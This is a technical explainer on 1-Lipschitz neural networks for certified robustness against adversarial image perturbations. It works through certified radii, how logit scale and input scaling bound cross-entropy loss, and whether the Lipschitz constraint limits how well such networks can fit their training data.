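# Underfitting, bounded logits and cross-entropy loss in 1-Lipschitz neural networks

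## Lipschitz bounds, margins and certified radii

A 1-Lipschitz neural network is a network whose output never changes by more than its input does. Researchers build such networks mainly to classify images. An attacker can often change an ordinary image classifier's prediction by altering a picture so slightly that a person would not notice. Such altered pictures are called adversarial examples. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a slight alteration can shift the output only slightly, so each prediction comes with a distance within which no alteration can change it.

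*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of this work, compares Lipschitz networks with other defences. Adversarial training feeds altered images to the network as it learns, which makes it harder to fool but gives no guarantee. Formal verification proves properties of a trained network, but the computation required grows quickly with the network's size. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of each image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. A Lipschitz network gives its guarantee from a single pass of the image through the network.

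The usual complaint about 1-Lipschitz networks is that they are less accurate than ordinary ones, and part of the gap already appears on the training images.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the list has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries. The network returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The logits are written F₁, F₂ and so on, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction.

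The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(F_k) / Σ_j exp(F_j)

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is −log p_y, where y is the true class. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of this number over the training images. Take an invented case with three classes and logits of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2, where the first class is the true one. The softmax gives it a probability of 0.50, and the loss is 0.69. The prediction is right, but the stated confidence is only 50%. (Calibration is the agreement between confidence of this sort and how often the network is in fact right.)

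The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, here 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. It is negative when the network misclassifies the image.

### The certified radius

A network F has Lipschitz bound L if, for any two inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

where the bars mean ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The smallest L that works is the network's Lipschitz constant. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so in practice people work with a proven upper limit, and a 1-Lipschitz network is one whose construction guarantees L = 1.

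Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used such a bound to derive a guarantee about predictions. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image that the network classifies correctly.

1. Let a be the resulting change in the true class's logit and b the change in some rival's logit. The Lipschitz bound gives √(a² + b²) ≤ L‖δ‖.
2. The true class's lead over that rival changes by a − b, and |a − b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 L‖δ‖.
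3. The margin is the smallest of these leads, so the prediction survives whenever ‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 L).

The √2 in the certified radius covers the worst case, in which the true logit falls and another logit rises by the same amount. With a margin of 0.4 and L = 1, the radius is 0.4 / 1.414 ≈ 0.28, measured on pixel values from 0 to 1. A two-class network often has a single output f(x) whose sign gives the class. In that case the √2 drops out and the radius is |f(x)|.

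A large margin does not make a prediction robust if L is also large. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for ResNet-56, an ordinary network, and for a 1-Lipschitz network. The ResNet's margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times that distance, even though its margin, calculated from the formula, is only about 0.34.

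A loose Lipschitz bound on an ordinary network doesn't help much either. For a small network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues could certify a median radius of 0.012, while an actual attack needed perturbations with a median size of 0.97. Most of that gap came from the bound, which they estimated to be about 40 times the network's true Lipschitz constant. When they trained the same network with the bound in the loss, the median certified radius rose to 1.02.

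A certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if a network confidently misclassifies an image, it is guaranteed to stay wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood.

### How people build 1-Lipschitz networks

The Lipschitz bounds of consecutive layers multiply, so two layers with bounds L₁ and L₂ together have bound L₁ · L₂. If every layer has bound 1, so does the whole network, whatever its depth. This makes the design practical, because each layer's bound can be enforced separately.

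A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias. The bias shifts all outputs equally, so it doesn't affect L. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, explain that enforcing the constraint after training, by dividing each matrix by its spectral norm, shrinks the range of the outputs by the product of those norms. The constraint has to be present during training so that the optimizer can search for weights that fit the data under it.

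Norm-bounded layers rescale their weights at every training step so that they never lengthen a vector. The almost-orthogonal (AOL) layer of Prach and Lampert does this with little computation. For each column of a free parameter matrix, it sums the absolute values of the column's inner products with every column, including itself, and divides the column by the square root of that sum. For a matrix with columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the sums are 2 and 3, so the columns are divided by √2 and √3. The resulting matrix preserves the length of vectors in one direction and shrinks vectors in the perpendicular direction to about 41% of their length.

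That second number illustrates a general problem with norm-bounded layers. One layer may shrink the directions that the previous layer preserved, so the signal can weaken with depth, and so can the gradient during training. Orthogonal layers avoid this because an orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector. The Cayley layer, for instance, starts from a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A and computes (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which is always orthogonal. Skew Orthogonal Convolutions (SOC) use a matrix exponential for the same purpose. AOL falls between norm-bounded and orthogonal layers. Its bound is tight when the columns are orthogonal, so training tends to push the weights toward orthogonality without enforcing it.

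Convolutions, the layers that slide a small filter over the image, are harder to constrain than plain matrices, and most published layer types differ mainly in how they do it. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) tested seven such types under equal training time. Skip connections add a layer's input to its output, and the Lipschitz bounds add too, so x + g(x) has bound 2 when g has bound 1. The Convex Potential Layer avoids this by subtracting a specially matched term from x.

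The network applies activation functions between its linear layers. The common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It is 1-Lipschitz, but it can shorten vectors, as when (−2, 3) becomes (0, 3). Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks usually prefer activations that sort their inputs, because sorting preserves length. MaxMin sorts values in pairs with the larger one first, so (−2, 3) becomes (3, −2). GroupSort sorts groups of any size.

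A "proven" radius can be wrong in practice. Some methods estimate the spectral norm with the power method, an iterative procedure that approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, L is too small and every radius is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a case in which a flawed method certified a model as robust at radius 1.58 on 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, although the model had adversarial examples well inside that radius.

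### Certified accuracy and the 36/255 yardstick

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly, whatever the radius. On CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert report 83.4% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy for an ordinary convolutional network. Their largest AOL network has 71.6% clean accuracy and 64.0% certified accuracy at radius 36/255.

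The field's usual threshold, 36/255, goes back to *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018). That paper mostly considered a different threat, an attacker who may change every input value by up to 2/255, about two steps on the 256-step brightness scale. To get a comparable Euclidean radius, it matched the volumes of the two regions using ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞. Setting d = 1,024, the number of pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, gives 36/255. Counting all 3,072 input values would have given about 63/255. The threshold is therefore a convention with a loose geometric justification, and it is useful now because everyone reports it.

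An ℓ2 radius of 36/255, about 0.14, is small. An attacker could reach it by changing a single colour value by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a step each. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a margin of 0.2 is enough to certify this radius.

Papers often also report certified accuracy at 72/255 and 108/255, and the ranking can change with the threshold. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) lists a 2021 SOC network with 76.3% clean accuracy and the large AOL network with 71.6%. Their certified accuracies are close at 36/255, 62.6% for SOC and 64.0% for AOL, but at 108/255 the SOC network certifies 36.0% of images and the AOL network 49.0%. The AOL result is still the highest in the table at that threshold, above the new model that the paper introduces.

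Certified accuracy also influences how the networks are trained. Prach and colleagues tuned the learning rate, other training settings and the loss for certified accuracy at 36/255. Published clean accuracies in this field therefore mostly come from networks that were not tuned for clean accuracy, and they are a poor guide to how well a 1-Lipschitz network could fit the data.

### Logit scale and temperature

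Before the softmax, many training recipes multiply all logits by a constant, the logit scale s:

loss = −log [ exp(s·F_y) / Σ_j exp(s·F_j) ]

In the three-class example, s = 1 gives the true class a probability of 0.50 and a loss of 0.69, while s = 4 gives a probability of 0.82 and a loss of 0.19. The prediction and the certified radius are the same in both cases. Scaling raises the margin from 0.4 to 1.6, but it also raises the network's Lipschitz bound from 1 to 4, and the two increases cancel in the radius. Scaling does change how strongly training pushes the weights.

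Temperature is the inverse of the scale, T = 1/s, so a high temperature means flat probabilities. Not all the papers use the word this way. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) multiply the logits by a parameter τ that they call the temperature, and they note that common software leaves it at 1. Prach and Lampert divide the logits by a temperature t, which they set to 1/4. Both τ = 4 and t = 1/4 give a logit scale of s = 4, so "raising the temperature" increases the scale in the first paper and decreases it in the second. Brau and colleagues also divide by the temperature, as do Prach and colleagues.

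Prach and Lampert also subtract an offset from the true class's logit during training, so that the loss becomes small only when the network achieves a margin. Their offset of √2 corresponds to a certified radius of 1. Finally, they multiply the whole loss by t, which rescales the gradients without changing the optimal solution.

### Underfitting, overfitting and the generalization gap

A network underfits when its accuracy or loss is poor on the training set. It overfits when it does well on the training set but much worse on new images. The generalization gap is the difference between its performance on the training set and on new images. The scores below are invented.

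| Network | Training accuracy | Training loss | Test accuracy | Gap in accuracy | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0.03 | 78% | 21 points | Overfits |
| B | 74% | 0.95 | 72% | 2 points | Underfits |
| C | 96% | 0.90 | 85% | 11 points | Underfits in loss only |

Network B has by far the smallest gap but also the lowest test accuracy, so choosing the network with the smallest gap would select the worst classifier in the table. Network C classifies nearly every training image correctly, but with such low confidence that its loss is almost as high as B's. Both patterns matter for 1-Lipschitz networks because the constraint limits how far apart the logits can be, which in turn limits confidence.

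The Lipschitz constraint does not obviously limit which images a network can classify correctly. As Béthune and colleagues point out at the start of their paper, dividing an ordinary network's logits by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any of its predictions. This raises the question of why 1-Lipschitz networks so often misclassify their own training images, even though they could draw any class boundary.

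## How a Lipschitz bound limits logits and cross-entropy

Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, so shrinking all the logits by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Cross-entropy also depends on the gaps between logits, which a Lipschitz bound limits. Béthune and colleagues point out that a 1-Lipschitz network cannot bring cross-entropy to zero, and they suggest that this may be why people think such networks are inexpressive.

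### What the bound caps

Take a two-class network with a single output f(x) and labels y = +1 and y = −1. The Lipschitz bound is

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

A Lipschitz bound limits how much the output can differ between two inputs, but not the output at any single input, because adding a constant to f leaves every difference unchanged and the bias in the last layer can add any constant. If f is 1-Lipschitz, so is f + 1000. If f takes values between −5 and 5, f + 1000 assigns every image to class +1 with a probability indistinguishable from 1.

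A 1-Lipschitz classifier f can have a loss near zero on all the images of one class, but this raises its loss on the other class. Two CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can be at most √3072 ≈ 55.4 apart, the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. If f equals 1000 on one image, it is at least 944 on every other image, so each image of class −1 has a loss of at least 944 at a logit scale of 1.

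### The floor for two points with opposite labels

With logit scale s, the two-class version of cross-entropy is

loss = log(1 + exp(−s · y · f(x)))

The signed score y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right. Let x₊ be a point with label +1 and x₋ a point with label −1, a distance d apart.

1. Their signed scores are f(x₊) and −f(x₋). The sum is f(x₊) − f(x₋), which is at most Ld. Any bias cancels.
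2. The loss is a convex function of the signed score, so the average loss of the two points is at least the loss at their average score. That average score is at most Ld/2.
3. The loss falls as the score rises, so the average loss is at least log(1 + exp(−sLd/2)).

The network reaches this floor only if its output changes at the full rate L along the straight line between the points and crosses zero halfway. Adding a bias raises one point's score and lowers the other's by the same amount, which increases the average loss. With d = 1 and s = L = 1, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give an average loss of 0.474, while scores of 1 and 0 give 0.503.

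For two points at distance 1 and L = 1, the formula gives:

| Logit scale s | Best scaled score for each point | Probability of the true class | Lowest possible average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 50 | almost exactly 1 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Raising the scale from 1 to 10 lowers the floor on the loss by a factor of about 70. No finite scale removes the floor, because the exponential is never exactly zero. As the scale grows, the difference between the floor and zero fairly soon stops mattering in practice, since 32-bit arithmetic usually rounds a loss of 10⁻²² to zero.

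The scale s and the Lipschitz bound L enter the formula only as the product sL, so doubling either one has the same effect on the floor. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this equivalence. Dividing the logits by a temperature τ multiplies L by 1/τ, so the method drops the temperature from the loss and adjusts L instead.

### More than two classes

With several classes, the relevant quantity is the difference between two logits. Let x_a be an image of class a and x_b an image of class b, again a distance d apart. By the √2 argument behind the certified radius, F_a − F_b can change by at most √2 L per unit of distance. The lead of a over b at x_a plus the lead of b over a at x_b is therefore at most √2 Ld. An image's margin is at most its lead over any one other class, so the two margins also sum to at most √2 Ld.

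Dividing this bound by √2 L shows that if the network classifies both images correctly, their certified radii sum to at most d. So the certified balls around the two images cannot overlap, which is expected because a point inside both would need two different predictions.

The same convexity argument gives a floor of log(1 + exp(−sLd/√2)) for the pair, or 0.401 at d = 1 and s = L = 1. Suppose instead that there are ten images, one from each of ten classes, all at distance d from each other. Now nine rivals contribute to the softmax denominator of every image, and the floor on the average loss becomes

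log(1 + 9 · exp(−sLd/√2))

At d = 1 and L = 1, the floor is 1.69 for s = 1 and 0.0076 for s = 10. A 1-Lipschitz function can reach the floor on these ten points by giving each image a logit of d/√2 for its own class and zero for the others. The ten output vectors are then exactly d apart, the largest distance the bound allows.

### CIFAR-10 at the standard radius

A 1-Lipschitz network that classified every CIFAR-10 image correctly, with a certified radius of exactly 36/255 for each, would have a margin of √2 · 36/255 ≈ 0.20 on every image. For comparison, the large AOL network certifies 64.0% of images at this radius. If the nine wrong classes also have equal logits, the loss per image is log(1 + 9 · exp(−0.20 s)). The numbers below are calculated from this formula, not measured on a trained network.

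| Logit scale s | Probability of the true class | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 34 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of ln 10 = 2.30. At s = 1, a network that is perfect by the field's main benchmark has a loss only 8% lower. Judged by its loss alone, it would seem to have learned almost nothing. Reducing the loss to 0.01 at this margin requires a scale of about 34.

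For a given margin, the loss is highest when the nine incorrect classes have equal logits. At s = 1, a margin of 0.20 then gives a loss of 2.12. If only one incorrect logit were 0.20 below the correct one and the other eight were far lower, the loss would be 0.60. Any other arrangement with this margin gives a loss between these two values.

Trained networks can show low confidence. Chiron and colleagues trained a network modelled on ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with L = 1. It classified 63.1% of the test images correctly, but its average confidence was roughly 40%, about 23 points lower. An ordinary ResNet-18 with standard training was overconfident by 4.7 points. The researchers argue that the true class probabilities can change sharply between nearby images and that a function with a small L cannot follow such changes, so it has to spread probability more evenly than the data warrant.

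Part of this is easy to repair after training. For a 1-Lipschitz network, Chiron and colleagues found that multiplying the logits by about 1.85 gave the best calibration, and such rescaling leaves the predictions and certified radii as they were. (Training with a larger scale from the start is another matter, because it changes which function the network learns.)

The two-point floor probably does not explain all of the low confidence. In the datasets used in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023), the nearest training points of different classes were roughly 10 apart, in units that depend on how the inputs were scaled. If distances in a 1-Lipschitz network's training set are of that order, the two-point floor at s = 1 is only 0.0067. Trained networks seem to stay far above it. The 1-Lipschitz network that Brau and colleagues plotted had a margin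 of about 0.34 at its CIFAR-10 image, where a distance of 10 would in principle allow a margin of about 7. The floor is the lowest loss that any 1-Lipschitz function could reach on a few points. A single network may not be able to reach it on 50,000 images at once, and training may not find such a network even if one exists.

### Why a best function exists under the bound

Béthune and colleagues prove that the bound also guarantees that the loss has a minimum. Among all 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed and bounded set of inputs, at least one has the lowest possible expected cross-entropy. The same is not true of ordinary networks.

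1. Take a sequence of 1-Lipschitz functions whose loss approaches the lowest possible value.
2. The functions cannot grow without limit. If one of them has a very large value somewhere, it has a large value of the same sign everywhere, because it can change by no more than the diameter of the input set. It then misclassifies one of the two classes completely, with a loss roughly proportional to its size. This contradicts step 1.
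3. The functions are therefore bounded, and the Lipschitz condition prevents them from becoming arbitrarily steep. The Arzelà–Ascoli theorem shows that any such family contains a sequence that converges uniformly to a limit.
4. The limit is also 1-Lipschitz, and its loss is the lowest value.

Step 2 needs both classes in the data. With only one class, increasing the bias would always bring the loss closer to zero, so no best function would exist. The result also concerns functions in general, so a particular network may only come close to the best one.

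At this optimum, individual images still produce gradients. For a single image, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the true logit has size s(1 − p), where p is the probability of the true class. In the CIFAR-10 example at s = 1, p is 0.12, so the gradient for every correctly classified image is 88% of its maximum size. Béthune and colleagues prove that in the two-class case, the size of each training example's gradient stays above some positive constant at the optimum, while the gradients cancel on average. They therefore expect noisy gradients and oscillations late in training.

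### What happens without the bound

An unconstrained network's loss can approach zero, but only if its Lipschitz constant goes to infinity. Béthune and colleagues argue this from two training points with different labels. As the loss goes to zero, the output at one point must go to +∞ and the output at the other to −∞. The Lipschitz constant is at least the difference between these outputs divided by the distance between the points. That distance is fixed, so the constant grows without limit. In a network of fixed depth, at least one weight matrix must then also grow without limit. The predicted probabilities all go to 0 or 1, whatever the real uncertainty in the data.

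The floor formula, turned around, tells how fast this happens. To bring the average loss on a pair of opposite points down to ε, the network needs

L ≥ (2 / sd) · log(1 / (exp(ε) − 1))

With s = 1 and d = 1, a loss of 0.01 requires L of at least 9.2, a loss of 0.001 requires at least 13.8, and a loss of 0.0001 requires at least 18.4. Each tenfold reduction in loss adds about 4.6 to the required L, so L grows without bound, but slowly, as the loss approaches zero.

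Béthune and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional linear model, f(x) = Wx + b, and two inputs, −1 and 1, labeled −1 and 1 respectively. With b = 0, any positive W classifies both points correctly. At s = 1 the loss is 0.313 for W = 1, 0.0067 for W = 5 and 0.000045 for W = 10. Increasing W always lowers the loss, so no W minimizes it. Under the constraint |W| ≤ 1, the best choice is W = 1 and b = 0. Its loss of 0.313 is the lowest any 1-Lipschitz model can reach on two oppositely labeled points at distance 2.

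Gradient descent hides the problem because the gradient shrinks as W grows. Starting from W = 0 with a step size of 1, gradient descent takes about 150 steps to reach W = 5 and about 22,000 to reach W = 10. Béthune and colleagues report that first-order optimizers do not easily push the outputs of unconstrained networks to the extremes, while second-order methods in 64-bit arithmetic diverge as the theory predicts. They believe that weak optimizers and 32-bit rounding errors have kept most practitioners from noticing the divergence.

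They also tested for the effect in a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, recording the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix after each epoch (one pass through the training data). This norm grew fivefold over 25 epochs, although validation accuracy was already above 98% after the first epoch and then stayed around 99%. The growth appeared with both stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and was worse with Adam. Béthune and colleagues write that the norm continues to grow indefinitely, but 25 epochs on an easy dataset aren't enough to establish that. The network's Lipschitz constant may also have grown by a different factor than the largest layer norm. Still, the weights kept growing long after the predictions had stopped improving, as the argument implies. Béthune and colleagues note that in practice weight decay and similar techniques limit the growth. Weight decay penalizes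 large weights, so it also changes the quantity that training minimizes.

### Input scaling changes the cap

The floor depends on the distance d between images, which depends on how the training code represents them. If the code multiplies every pixel value by a constant c before the first layer, all distances are also multiplied by c. A network that is 1-Lipschitz in the scaled pixels is then c-Lipschitz in the original ones. Every c-Lipschitz function is c times some 1-Lipschitz function, so multiplying the inputs by c permits exactly the same functions as multiplying the logits by c.

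This makes settings hard to compare across experiments, sometimes even within one paper. Béthune and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 1 when they studied the effect of dataset size, and from 0 to 256 when they mapped the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A logit scale of 1 in the second experiment allows the same range of logits as a scale of 256 in the first, so comparing the two scales directly would be off by that factor.

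A common way to normalise images is to subtract each colour channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean shifts every image equally, so distances don't change. Dividing by a standard deviation of, say, 0.25 multiplies distances by 4, which has the same effect on the loss floor as quadrupling s. At d = 1 in original pixel units and s = L = 1, the two-point floor drops from 0.474 to 0.127. If the channels have different standard deviations, the smallest one determines the bound.

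The certified radius has to account for input scaling. If the inputs are scaled by a factor of 4, a radius of 0.56 in the scaled space is only 0.14 in original pixel values, so leaving out the conversion would overstate every radius fourfold. The conversion cancels the extra margin gained from scaling, just as it does for the logit scale.

### The last layer changes it too

The last layer of a classifier usually computes the logits as F(x) = W g(x) + b, where g(x) is the output of the earlier layers, W has one row per class, and b is the bias. To keep the whole network 1-Lipschitz, designers often require the rows of W to have length 1 and to be perpendicular to each other. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, argue that this makes learning harder, because turning one class's row to raise its logit forces all the other rows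 to turn as well, which disturbs what the network has learned about the other classes.

Their remedy is to keep each row at length 1 but let it point in any direction. The network as a whole is then no longer 1-Lipschitz, but g still is, and that is enough for a certificate. The difference between logits l and i changes by at most ‖W_l − W_i‖ per unit of distance, where W_l and W_i are the two rows. The certified radius is therefore the smallest value, over all rivals i, of

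(F_l(x) − F_i(x)) / ‖W_l − W_i‖

The bias appears in the logits but not in the denominator, since it cannot affect how fast they change.

The denominator is √2 for perpendicular rows, as before, and 2 for rows that point in opposite directions. Opposite rows therefore raise the cap on the summed margins of two images from 1.41d to 2d. At d = 1 and s = 1, this lowers the floor for that pair from 0.401 to 0.313. But not every pair of rows can be opposite. For K rows of length 1, the average squared distance between pairs is at most 2K/(K − 1), so the typical denominator is at most 1.49 with ten classes and 1.42 with a hundred, barely above √2.

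The results suggest that the higher cap isn't what helps. On CIFAR-100, freeing the rows of a 15-layer network raised clean accuracy from 42.9% to 47.7% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 28.8% to 33.5%. On CIFAR-10, Singla and colleagues saw no significant gain. The cap rises more with ten classes than with a hundred, so if it were responsible, CIFAR-10 should have gained more. Their explanation, that each row is freed from 99 constraints on CIFAR-100 and only 9 on CIFAR-10, fits better.

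Removing the length constraint as well lifts the cap entirely. Rows of length 34 have the same effect as a logit scale of 34, and longer rows keep lowering the cross-entropy as long as the images are classified correctly. When Singla and colleagues removed the constraint, they often got long rows and smaller certificates. Longer rows alone don't shrink a certificate, because they multiply its numerator and denominator by the same factor. The smaller certificates must come from what the rest of the network learns once long rows have made the loss small.

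In *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, Singla and Feizi replaced the last linear layer with a small network that has one hidden layer and no Lipschitz constraint. The earlier layers are still 1-Lipschitz, so changing the image x by a distance r moves their output g(x) by at most r. Any radius certified for the small network at g(x) therefore also holds for the image. Because the small network is unconstrained, the logits are unbounded and the loss no longer has a positive lower bound at any fixed distance. Singla and Feizi found that using the small network directly gave high clean accuracy but often very small certified radii. To get useful radii, they had to train it on perturbed versions of g(x) and penalize its curvature.

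## Whether the constraint stops a network from fitting its labels

A network with a high loss can still classify every training image correctly, so the floor on the loss doesn't imply that the constraint also lowers training accuracy. A short argument shows that the constraint need not lower accuracy at all. The argument is correct, but it doesn't account for the size of the margins or how people build and train these networks.

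### Rescaling an ordinary network

Suppose an ordinary network g classifies all its training images correctly. Béthune and colleagues argue as follows.

1. The network g has some finite Lipschitz constant L. This holds for any feed-forward network of affine layers and standard activations, because L is at most the product of the layers' own constants.
2. The function f = g/L is 1-Lipschitz, because dividing the outputs by L divides every difference between outputs by L.
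3. Dividing all logits by the same positive number does not change which one is largest. So f and g make the same prediction on every input.

Step 1 does not hold in general for dot-product attention, the central operation in transformer models, because attention is not Lipschitz over all possible inputs, as Brau and colleagues explain. But pixel values are bounded, and attention has a finite L on a bounded range of inputs, so the argument still works for images. Any upper bound on L is enough for step 2.

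The rescaled network has the same accuracy and the same adversarial examples as the original. The ResNet-56's margin, for example, falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A margin changes by at most √2 L per unit of distance, so this network's L is at least 10.2 / (1.414 × 0.07) ≈ 103. In the best case, L is known to be 103, and dividing the outputs by it leaves a margin of 0.099 and a certified radius of 0.07. If the available bound on L were 40 times too large, as Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated for their small network, the certified radius would be 0.0018, or about half a brightness step in a single colour value.

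With a margin of 0.099 and equal logits for the nine wrong classes, the rescaled network's cross-entropy at s = 1 is 2.21. Uniform guessing gives 2.30, so finding this network would barely lower the training loss at that scale.

There is one more gap to close. Step 2 constrains the network as a whole, while the networks people actually build constrain each layer. For a plain ReLU network this turns out not to matter for accuracy. ReLU(cz) equals c · ReLU(z) for any positive c, so one can divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm, shrink the biases to match, and obtain g divided by the product of the norms. Every layer then has bound 1 and every prediction is the same. The price is again margin, because the product of the norms is usually much larger than L. (The conversion gives norm-bounded layers. It does not in general give orthogonal ones.)

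### The signed distance function

Rescaling requires a trained network. Béthune and colleagues also construct a 1-Lipschitz classifier directly from the labels, and it has the largest possible margins.

Let A be the set of points with label +1 and B the set with label −1. The boundary consists of all points equally far from A and B. The signed distance function f(x) is the distance from x to this boundary, positive on A's side and negative on B's side. For example, take three training points on a line, at 0 (label +1), 1 (label −1) and 3 (label +1). The boundary points are 0.5 and 2, and f takes the values 0.5, −0.5 and 1 at the training points.

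The proof that f is 1-Lipschitz has two cases.

1. If x and x′ lie on the same side, the triangle inequality shows that their distances to the boundary differ by at most ‖x − x′‖.
2. If they lie on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary. The two distances therefore add up to at most ‖x − x′‖, and their sum is exactly the difference between f(x) and f(x′).

The construction requires A and B to be closed sets that do not touch. Any finite training set meets this requirement unless the same image appears with both labels. The slope of f is 1 almost everywhere, and |f(x)| is the distance from x to the decision boundary, so no other classifier with the same decisions can have larger certificates. Each training image gets a certified radius of at least half the distance to the nearest image with a different label.

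With more than two classes, Béthune and colleagues set the true class's logit to the distance to the boundary and all others to zero. The standard formula divides by √2, so it certifies only 71% of the true distance. The division is unnecessary here because the difference between any two of these logits changes at a rate of at most 1.

So 1-Lipschitz functions can represent any boundary between separated classes. The constraint limits how steeply the output changes on either side of the boundary, but not the boundary's shape.

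### Random labels and a snowflake

Even if a function that fits the labels exists, a network of practical size may be unable to compute it, or training may fail to find it. Béthune and colleagues tested for both problems on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, after replacing every label with a random one. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so a network can fit them only by memorizing each image.

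Their network had two orthogonal layers of 1,024 neurons each, pairwise sorting as the activation, and a final layer of 100 outputs with normalized weights. This is about 4.3 million weights, or 86 per training image. They trained it for 250 epochs with the Adam optimizer, a batch size of 1,000, pixel values from 0 to 1 and no data augmentation (random changes to the images during training). It reached 99.96% training accuracy. Its accuracy on new images was 1%, as it must be with random labels.

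This is strong evidence that networks with layerwise constraints can memorize a dataset of this size. But the cross-entropy run used a logit scale of 256, far above the default of 1, so it does not show that an ordinary training recipe would achieve the same fit. Data augmentation also makes the task harder, because the network has to fit many versions of each image.

Their second experiment used a two-dimensional input and a boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake, a curve made by repeatedly adding smaller triangles. They drew the fourth stage of the curve on a 400 × 400 pixel grid, with one class forming a ring and the other filling its centre and the outside. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network with five layers of 128 neurons to fit the signed distance function, and stopped when the average error fell below 1.

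The snowflake experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the random-label result. The network was trained on the correct distance at all 160,000 pixels, whereas a classifier is trained only on labels. The experiment shows that the network can represent a very jagged boundary when it is trained on distances to that boundary.

### Why ReLU networks lose slope

The case against 1-Lipschitz networks starts from the absolute value function. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) cites a proof by Huster, Chiang and Chadha that ReLU networks cannot approximate this function when their weights satisfy an ∞-norm constraint. This constraint caps the sum of absolute weights in each row, and it suits defenses against attackers who may change every input value slightly. Anil and colleagues also proved a related result for the spectral norm, which corresponds to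 Euclidean distance. A network is linear if every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1, the activations are monotonic and act on one value at a time, and the network's gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere.

Backpropagation through a 1-Lipschitz layer can only shrink or preserve the gradient's norm, so the network can have a slope of 1 only if every layer preserves it. ReLU does this only where its inputs are positive, and a ReLU whose inputs are always positive is the identity function.

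For example, an ordinary network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Both weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so the layerwise rescaling turns |x| into |x|/2. If the label is +1 when |x| > 1 and −1 otherwise, the rescaled network can still fit the labels, because (|x| − 1)/2 makes the same predictions as |x| − 1. But its certified radius is half as large, so at x = 3 the radius is 1 instead of 2.

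Sorting removes this loss. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin sorts the pair, and the last layer subtracts the smaller value from the larger and divides by √2. The result is exactly |x|, and every layer has a Lipschitz bound of 1.

Anil and colleagues measured the loss of slope in higher dimensions by training networks on a task whose best possible score, 1, requires a cone-shaped function with slope 1 almost everywhere. With 512 inputs and seven layers, ReLU networks scored 0.49, MaxMin networks scored 0.88, and networks that sort the whole layer at once scored 1.00.

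Lost slope can also reduce accuracy, and I think this is the more serious objection to using the rescaling argument as a guide to practice. When the training objective rewards steepness, a ReLU network can become steeper by keeping more of its units always active, which makes it closer to linear. Anil and colleagues saw signs of this on MNIST, where up to about 10% of the ReLU units under a tight Lipschitz constraint were active on every training image and so acted linearly. On a toy problem with three cones, they found that training for more slope could distort the shape of the learned function. A rescaled network with the right labels still exists in such a case, but training moves away from it.

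### What the universality theorems cover

Anil and colleagues proved that sorting networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set. Béthune and colleagues use this universal approximation theorem to show that a 1-Lipschitz network can reach zero classification error on separated classes. If the classes are at least ε apart, the signed distance function is at least ε/2 from zero on all the data, so an approximation with error below ε/2 has the right sign at every data point.

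However, the theorem only covers networks that limit the length of each row in the first weight matrix and the sum of absolute values of each row in the later ones, not networks that limit the spectral norm. The proof runs two networks side by side and sorts their outputs, which requires stacking their weight matrices. Stacking two copies of an orthogonal matrix gives a matrix that lengthens vectors by a factor of √2, which breaks the spectral norm limit but not the row limit.

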